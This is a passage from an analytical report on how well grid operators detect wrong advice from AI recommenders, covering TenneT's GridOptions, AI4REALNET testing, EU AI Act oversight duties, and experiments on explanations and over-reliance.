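A follow-up at TenneT could use the existing software. Operators already choose a version of the data before they start, so researchers could provide one in which a line is in service although the maintenance schedule lists it as out. The researchers could mix such cases with ones where the data is correct, and record which strategies each operator rejects and why. They would need the reasons because an operator who rejects a strategy for requiring too much switching hasn't found the data error.

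Eight people are few, however. If each operator meets one planted error and all eight catch it, the detection rate could still be well below 100%. For *n* errors caught out of *n*, the lowest rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

lowest rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 8, the lowest rate is 69%. With five planted errors for each operator, *n* is 40 and the lowest rate rises to 93%. The formula assumes that each catch is independent. This is optimistic because an operator who has found one error will look harder for the next. Operators will also look harder when they know they are being tested, so results from an announced test are probably better than their performance on an ordinary shift.

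The eight operators are the tool's only users, so TenneT cannot recruit anyone else. Repeating the test a few times a year, with one or two errors planted in normal training, would give more data and make the operators less suspicious.

### The AI4REALNET framework and its tests

The European project AI4REALNET, which produced the AINETUS platform, has the partners to run a larger trial. RTE and TenneT both belong to it, as do organisations from rail and air traffic control. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), describe three ways of dividing the work:

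- Under *AI-assisted full human control*, the program gathers information and suggests actions, and the operator decides and acts.
- Under *joint human-AI decision-making*, both can observe, decide and act, and each learns from the other.
- Under *full AI-based control*, the program handles whole functions by itself, and the operator directs them and intervenes if something fails.

They apply the framework to GridOptions, which offers only the first of these. They think TenneT should move on only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable enough. That order makes sense, since in the third arrangement operators would ideally not need to look inside the program.

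The framework suggests several additions to GridOptions that would make operators more likely to check its recommendations. Operators could enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the recommended ones. The system could also alert them when it recommends an action they have never seen, or ask whether a recommendation fits what they already know about the grid. The question is the most promising of these for catching wrong inputs, because it makes operators use their own knowledge, but if it appeared with every recommendation, they would soon click it away. The version that Leyli-abadi and colleagues assessed had none of these functions, and TenneT had not yet carried out a comprehensive risk assessment.

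The project also has a protocol for testing its recommenders. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, which appear to cover all three industries. Special programs disturb the simulated networks with cyberattacks and failures. The protocol also covers workload, trust and user experience, which are assessed through the InteractiveAI interface. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the evaluation is organised as two validation campaigns.

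The protocol includes disturbances partly because of the law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which deals with real-time congestion management, takes that article as a starting point. In the protocol, resilience means how well the system recovers after a disturbance.

Measuring how well the grid recovers doesn't show whether operators detect the agent's errors. Suppose a simulated failure removes a line. If the agent responds well, it gives the operator good advice and there is no error to find. If it responds badly, it may recommend something harmful, the operator may accept it, and a second recommendation may then repair the damage. The recovery figure could look respectable even though the operator missed the error. To measure detection, the researchers would have to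 record what the agent recommended at each step, whether it was bad, and what the operator did.

Some disturbances could test whether operators can check the system's recommendations. For example, a simulated cyberattack could falsify a measurement, giving the operator a wrong input to find. The summary doesn't mention showing operators deliberately wrong recommendations, though the full protocol may include them. If it doesn't, researchers could add them with little extra work, since the interface and scenarios already exist.

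Bessa's presentation in February 2026 included no results from operators. He said one reason for hosting the software at LF Energy was human-in-the-loop testing in line with the AI Act, and he mentioned collaboration with AI-EFFECT, a testing and experimentation facility. A trial there or at RTE would be far more informative if it reported the errors operators missed as well as the trust scores.

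### Approval in stages

A TSO also needs a rule for deciding when a recommender is ready for the control room. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose a three-stage process in a paper for CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. Developers specify the requirements, then develop the system offline, and finally run it online under supervision. Set criteria determine whether the system can move from one stage to the next.

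The case study is an AI system that sets protection devices, which disconnect a line during a fault, and not a recommender for operators. The process would be easy enough to apply to recommenders. For example, a TSO could require that a recommender pass a full AC study with every fault on the official list before any operator sees it. Fixed criteria stop a development team from moving ahead just because a demonstration went well.

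Supervised operation is a weak safeguard unless somebody has measured the supervisors. In that stage the operator is supposed to catch whatever the offline tests missed, and those are likely to be the subtler errors. Waiting for them to occur naturally is slow. If a tool makes one recommendation each evening and 1% are bad, a TSO needs about 300 evenings for a 95% chance of meeting even one:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

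Even then, a bad recommendation that nobody notices may never be recorded. For example, operators might accept it and attribute the next day's overload to an error in the weather forecast. Planting errors before the move to online operation would show within days what share of them operators detect, and a TSO could make a minimum detection rate one of the criteria for going online.

### What the AI Act requires of displays and operators

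EU law may eventually require some of this. Of the systems the AI Act permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest requirements, and two of the Act's articles directly concern what operators see and how they respond. It is less certain whether a grid recommender counts as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, limitations and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. A TSO that develops a recommender and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the user, so it would have to write these instructions for its own control room.

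Useful instructions for a grid recommender would name what the program leaves out, as Gardner and colleagues' list of constraints does for the Aachen prototype. The article doesn't prescribe a method of explanation, and a bar chart of Shapley values wouldn't necessarily satisfy it. A table of loadings with a clear statement of what it leaves out might come closer to doing so.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a person to decide on, as a grid recommender does.

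Recommenders meet the duty to let people disregard the output almost by definition, because they leave the decision to the operator. The duty to let people detect anomalies is much harder to meet, and neither the ACAT trial nor the GridOptions trial could be used to prove that a system meets it. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider might argue that training and a written warning are enough. A regulator who wanted better evidence would have to ask for it.

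Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because an operator who understands the bias can still accept a strategy based on a wrong solar forecast if the screen shows nothing to compare the forecast with.

### Whether a recommender is a safety component

These duties apply to a grid recommender only if it is classed as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. A program used by a TSO is therefore high-risk under this category only if it is a safety component.

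The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help with this, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft excludes systems that don't perform a direct protective function. This favours the view that recommenders fall outside the category. A protection relay disconnects a line before it is damaged, whereas a recommender only displays a proposal, which has no effect until an operator acts on it.

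However, Cuatrecasas reports that under the same draft, human involvement doesn't rule out a high-risk classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. A TSO therefore can't escape the duties just because an operator makes the final decision. If it could, Article 14's reference to systems that provide recommendations would apply to very little.

These tools serve quite different purposes. A planning program that looks for topologies with lower redispatch costs is mainly an economic tool, because without it operators would keep the grid secure by more expensive means. An assistant that proposes an action minutes before an overloaded line disconnects is much more closely connected to safety. The system in Vogt and colleagues' case study, which determines the settings of protection devices, is more closely connected still.

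GridOptions falls between the planning program and the emergency assistant. It works a day ahead, and operators can reject everything it proposes. But its purpose is to prevent congestion, which Viebahn and colleagues describe as a major risk that can lead to cascading failures and a blackout. A regulator could cite that description to argue that the tool is a safety component, and TenneT could reply that the operators and the relays provide the protection. Under the draft's wording, TenneT's reply seems slightly stronger for the present version, but it would be weaker for a version that operators used in real time.

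The draft's examples may not settle the question either, since the European Commission notes that they aren't exhaustive and that it may update them. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow preparatory task, but McCann FitzGerald consider this exemption of limited relevance to critical infrastructure.

TSOs have some time to prepare for the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date applies to the systems in Annex III.

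The same law narrows the definition of a safety component. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates that change to 2 August 2028, the day the duties for AI built into regulated products also begin, so the change probably concerns those products and not electricity supply.

Tools already in service may have even longer to comply. Under Article 111 of the Act, high-risk systems in use before the duties apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If GridOptions is high-risk, its current version could be exempt. The editing functions that TenneT is considering might end that exemption, and TenneT would then need evidence that its operators can oversee a tool whose strategies they also write.

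## Experiments outside the grid on whether explanations expose wrong advice

The ACAT and GridOptions trials included no deliberately bad recommendations, so the best evidence on whether explanations help people catch bad advice comes from other fields. A few experiments took place in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Most used online tasks, such as judging emails or job applicants, which have little in common with an operator's work. But researchers know the right answers in those tasks, so they can count how often people follow wrong advice.

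### An AI recommender in a simulated chemical plant

The setting closest to a grid control room is a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Researchers from the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin used it for a series of experiments. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of chemical engineering students. The paper gives a total of 47 students but lists groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. Both groups had an alarm list and the plant's procedures on screen, and one group also had an AI recommender.

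The recommender combines two models. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identifies the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before the first alarm, and selects the relevant step of the procedure. If that step needs an exact setting, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve, a reinforcement-learning agent calculates it. The probabilistic model also produces a range for the setting. If the agent's value falls outside the range, the display shows only the range. This is a sensible safeguard against a strange output from the agent, but both models use the same plant measurements, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

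Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, a pressure controller failed and the student had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a fault in the cooling system set off many alarms at once and threatened to overheat the reactor.

| Measure | Students with the recommender, compared with those without |
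|---|---|
| Time to act and to recover | Shorter |
| Match with the expert response in the manual | Closer |
| Self-rated workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Severity of the consequences for the plant | About the same |

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) claims in its abstract and conclusion that situational awareness increased with the recommender, but its detailed results show that it fell. Even those results are hard to interpret, because students with and without the recommender answered questions that test different kinds of understanding. Students without it were asked why an alarm had gone off, while students with it were asked what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. However, a standard self-rating questionnaire also gave lower scores with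 the recommender, so the fall may be real.

Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's suggestions as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as an error, so the experiment didn't test whether students would notice wrong advice.

Because the advice in this experiment was always right, checking it wasted time and so looks like a weakness. Eye tracking showed that some students looked only at the recommender, while others compared its advice with the procedures. One student who compared them took longer to recover and had worse consequences than another who simply followed the recommended steps and values. A comparison of two students proves little. The slower student might also have caught the error if one of the recommended valve settings had been wrong.

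The comparison appears to be part of a wider experiment with 92 participants, mostly master's students, who had an hour of training. Amazu and colleagues report that many participants who had the recommender preferred the ordinary procedures, and some used the AI only when they had no time to work through them. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Since the advice was supposedly optimal, this was probably under-reliance. The participant in the ACAT trial had a similar difficulty with bus numbers. In both cases, better wording might have helped more than an explanation.

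### Why explanations can raise accuracy without exposing errors

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants worked on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

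Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies reported better decisions with explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 70. Anything that makes the person accept more of the AI's advice, even an explanation unrelated to the case, will tend to move their score towards 90. The score would improve even if the person caught fewer of the AI's ten errors.

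*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Some participants gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. The study concludes that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

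### When a check is worth its cost

That choice can be written as a simple rule. Checking a recommendation pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is bad, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss the operator would then avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking. If *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.8 and *L* is 50, the check is worth 2. It pays on a quiet evening when it costs 1, but not in an emergency when the same few minutes cost 3.

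| Case | *p* | *d* | *L* | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.05 | 0.8 | 50 | 2 |
| More accurate recommender | 0.02 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Recommendation with a useful warning | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50 | 16 |
| Recommendation without a warning | 0.025 | 0.8 | 50 | 1 |
| Wrong forecast, rerun with the same forecast | 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The second row shows why people stop checking a good recommender. The few remaining errors cost as much as before, but they are now too rare to justify a check that costs 1. The next two rows use the earlier example of an alarm that flags 20 of 100 recommendations, including eight of the ten bad ones. With this alarm, checking a flagged recommendation is worthwhile even in an emergency.

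In the last row, the check is useless however easy it is, because the operator's simulator uses the same wrong forecast. Calling a solar park might take more effort than rerunning the simulation, but it could reveal the error.

The rule leaves out the harm from rejecting good advice. Suppose that in the original example the check also leads the operator to reject one good recommendation in ten, with a harm of 10 each time. The expected harm is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.95, which reduces the value of the check from 2 to 1.05.

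An explanation can help by making the check easier or more likely to succeed. It can also change the operator's estimate of *p*, which is more dangerous. If an operator believes, because the explanation is fluent, that the chance of an error is 2% when it is really 5%, the check will no longer seem worthwhile.

### Displayed reasoning and knowledge the AI lacks

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 online participants decided whether to hire job applicants, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 applicants, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. This rating had the largest weight in the formula that determined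 the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI couldn't see it.

An operator is in the same position when they know that a line is out for repair and the recommender's database doesn't. Good use of the AI would mean overriding it more often in the second phase, and participants in every group did so. Those who saw the AI's reasoning did it less:

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first phase | Agreement with the AI, second phase | Gain in accuracy between phases |
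|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Showing the reasoning raised agreement by about four points in the second phase, and participants gained less from their extra knowledge. The short version had about the same effect as the long one, so shortening an assistant's explanation may not solve the problem.

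The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it appears in the last column. In the first phase, when participants knew no more than the AI, seeing its reasoning had modestly improved their decisions, so they started from a higher level and had less to gain. The extra agreement is still worrying because it occurred even though participants knew exactly what the AI was missing, which operators usually have to work out for themselves.

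A field experiment on written rationales with better-qualified participants supports the same conclusion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some received only a recommendation, and others received a recommendation with a written rationale.

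Lane and colleagues found that people who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than people without AI. Adding rationales made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. The extra compliance must have done about as much harm as good, so the rationales probably discouraged some useful overrides. People complied more when the text was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. A language model can easily write text with both qualities for a bad recommendation, such as a switching plan based on an old forecast.

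### Explanations that people can inspect and correct

Other explanations give people something specific to disagree with. A concept bottleneck model first decides whether certain recognisable features are present, then makes its prediction from those features alone. One that identifies sparrows might report a striped chest and a white throat. A user who sees that the chest is plain knows that the prediction rests on a mistake.

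Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models with 705 participants. In one experiment people had to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, and in the other they had to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items. For those with AI support, the model's answer was right on eight and wrong on two.

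| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six features | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six features the user can change | 83% | 83% |

These totals mostly reflect cases in which the model was right, because eight of its ten answers were correct. When it was wrong about an email, 55% of judgments were right among people who saw only its answer, compared with 68% among people who also saw the features. The totals imply that both groups followed correct answers about 87% of the time, so the features helped people reject wrong advice without making them much less likely to follow correct advice. Using Benk and Miller's formulas, sensitivity is about 1.3 without the features and 1.6 with them.

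This is direct evidence that an explanation can expose errors, but it isn't strong. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment with birds found no significant difference between the groups when the model was wrong.

Letting people change a feature and see a new prediction had mixed results. With birds, people changed 33% of the features the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they mostly corrected real mistakes. They were also more accurate on birds where they changed a feature (88% against 79%). With emails, where a feature such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, changing features didn't improve accuracy.

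About a third of the people who could change features never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on birds the model had misidentified rose from 60% to 65%. Some of that rise may come from motivation, because people who bother to change features may also look harder at the pictures. Those who changed features rated the model lower than other users did on one question about its competence, although they were more accurate in the bird experiment. A developer who judged the display by trust scores might therefore have removed the option to change features, even though it was the most useful part.

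A grid recommender could offer something similar by listing the main facts behind its advice, such as "line A–E: in service" or "solar output at noon: 400 MW", and letting the operator change them. An operator with information that isn't in the database could then test the input data, whereas editing the recommended switching, as in the Aachen prototype, tests the optimiser's choice. A line's status would probably work better than a vaguer item such as "stressed area", for the same reason that a striped chest worked better than time pressure.

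### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify an answer, and this argument accounts for much of the pattern. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however the AI explains its answer. When an explanation mentions a striped chest, a user can look for it in the photograph, but a user can't learn from an AI's reasoning about an applicant's education whether the applicant's personality should change the decision.

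People may not verify an answer even when they can. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, about a third of those who could change features never did. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, who argue only that the chance to verify is necessary. But it does mean that designers who make a check possible also have to make it quick and give people a reason to use it.

The email experiment is harder to explain with Fok and Weld's theory. No feature proves that an email is fraudulent, since many honest emails ask for a quick reply. Yet showing the features helped people reject wrong answers, so an explanation can be useful even when it lets people check only one of the assumptions. Fok and Weld could reasonably reply that this is partial verification, but if every helpful explanation counts as partial verification, no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

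Explanations also have uses beyond a single decision, such as helping developers debug a recommender, so the argument is most convincing as a test for displays meant to help with an immediate decision.

Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. *Outcome-graded* reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, while *strategy-graded* reliance depends on whether following it was a sensible strategy at the time. Suppose an operator has two minutes to act, which is too short to check the advice, and a recommender that is right 95% of the time. The operator follows the advice and it fails. They over-relied if judged by the outcome, but their strategy was probably right, and the fault lies with a design that gave them no way to check the advice in time.

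### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people check recommendations too little, designers can require them to think before seeing one, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with a positive effect. They list explanations based on examples, explanations based on the influence of features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Each of these findings is tentative because it rests on only one to three studies.

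A common form of cognitive forcing has people record their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Amazu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for control rooms, in which operators would use their own judgement first and then choose whether to see the AI's suggestion. They based this recommendation on watching participants struggle and didn't test it against the ordinary display.

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't stop its explanation from swaying people. All of Chen and colleagues' participants decided first, and displayed reasoning still increased their agreement with the AI. Because every group did so, the experiment can't show how much deciding first helped. People also decided before seeing the advice in 20 of the review's 22 studies, so much of the recorded over-reliance occurred despite this.

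The method has a further weakness for grid operators. An operator who plans tomorrow's switching from the same solar forecast as the recommender may well reach the same wrong answer, and will then feel more confident when the recommendation matches their plan.

A better first question would be about the inputs. Before the program shows its strategies, the operator could note which equipment is out of service and whether the forecast looks plausible, and the program could compare those notes with its database. This would take a minute or two. There is time for this in an evening analysis, but probably not after an unplanned outage.

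### Which findings carry over to a control room

Most of these experiments used people without special knowledge of the task. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, and the participants in the plant experiment were mostly students. Experts might do better because they know more and trust their own judgement, but Chen and colleagues suggest they could also do worse if the AI's reasoning uses the confident jargon of their field. Lane and colleagues' evaluators complied more when they read a rationale, so practice at judging such cases may not protect people. None of the experiments tested grid operators, and the American engineer distrusted ACAT because its advice was visibly poor.

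In other respects, operators are better placed than the participants. Chen and colleagues paid 7.5 cents for each correct decision, so a careful check was hardly worth the effort. An operator's mistake can overload a line, so *L* is far larger. Operators also have a simulator, so they can check the predicted flows with little effort and will probably find a calculation error if there is one. The results from these experiments are therefore probably too pessimistic for calculation errors.

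However, experiments with frequent errors probably overstate how often operators would detect bad advice in a control room where it is rare. One answer in five was wrong in Bogani and colleagues' experiments, and people who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. If only 1% of a recommender's advice is bad, an operator could go months without seeing an error. Researchers have a practical reason to include more errors, since a participant who judged 40 recommendations at a 1% error rate would have only a 33% chance of seeing any.

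Time pressure probably makes matters worse. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, gave 32 people a time-limited task of choosing one of four locations in a two-storey building. An AI suggested the best location and was right 75% of the time. Participants used two displays in the same augmented-reality headset, a flat map of the building and an "X-ray" view that showed the locations through the walls. They over-relied on the AI more with the X-ray view, partly because its images looked so realistic. The researchers had expected this view to help people judge the suggestions, because they didn't have to relate a map to the building.

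The experiment compared two displays under the same pressure, so it doesn't measure the effect of pressure. But its result is a reason not to assume that a more vivid picture of the grid will lead to better checking. In the plant experiment, some participants used the AI only when they were short of time. If grid operators do the same, they will rely on a recommender most when they have the least time to check its advice.

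Shared data faults are the hardest case to study, partly because a common measure of reliance leaves them out. Many studies calculate *relative self-reliance*, which is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. This measure excludes cases in which the person and the advice were both wrong from the start.

Suppose an outdated forecast produces 20 bad recommendations. In 16 cases, the operator's own plan is also wrong because it uses the same forecast, and the operator accepts the recommendation. In the other four, the operator has seen a live meter reading and starts with a good plan, which they keep in three cases. Their relative self-reliance is 75%, even though they have accepted 17 of the 20 bad recommendations. A trial with grid operators would need to report both figures.
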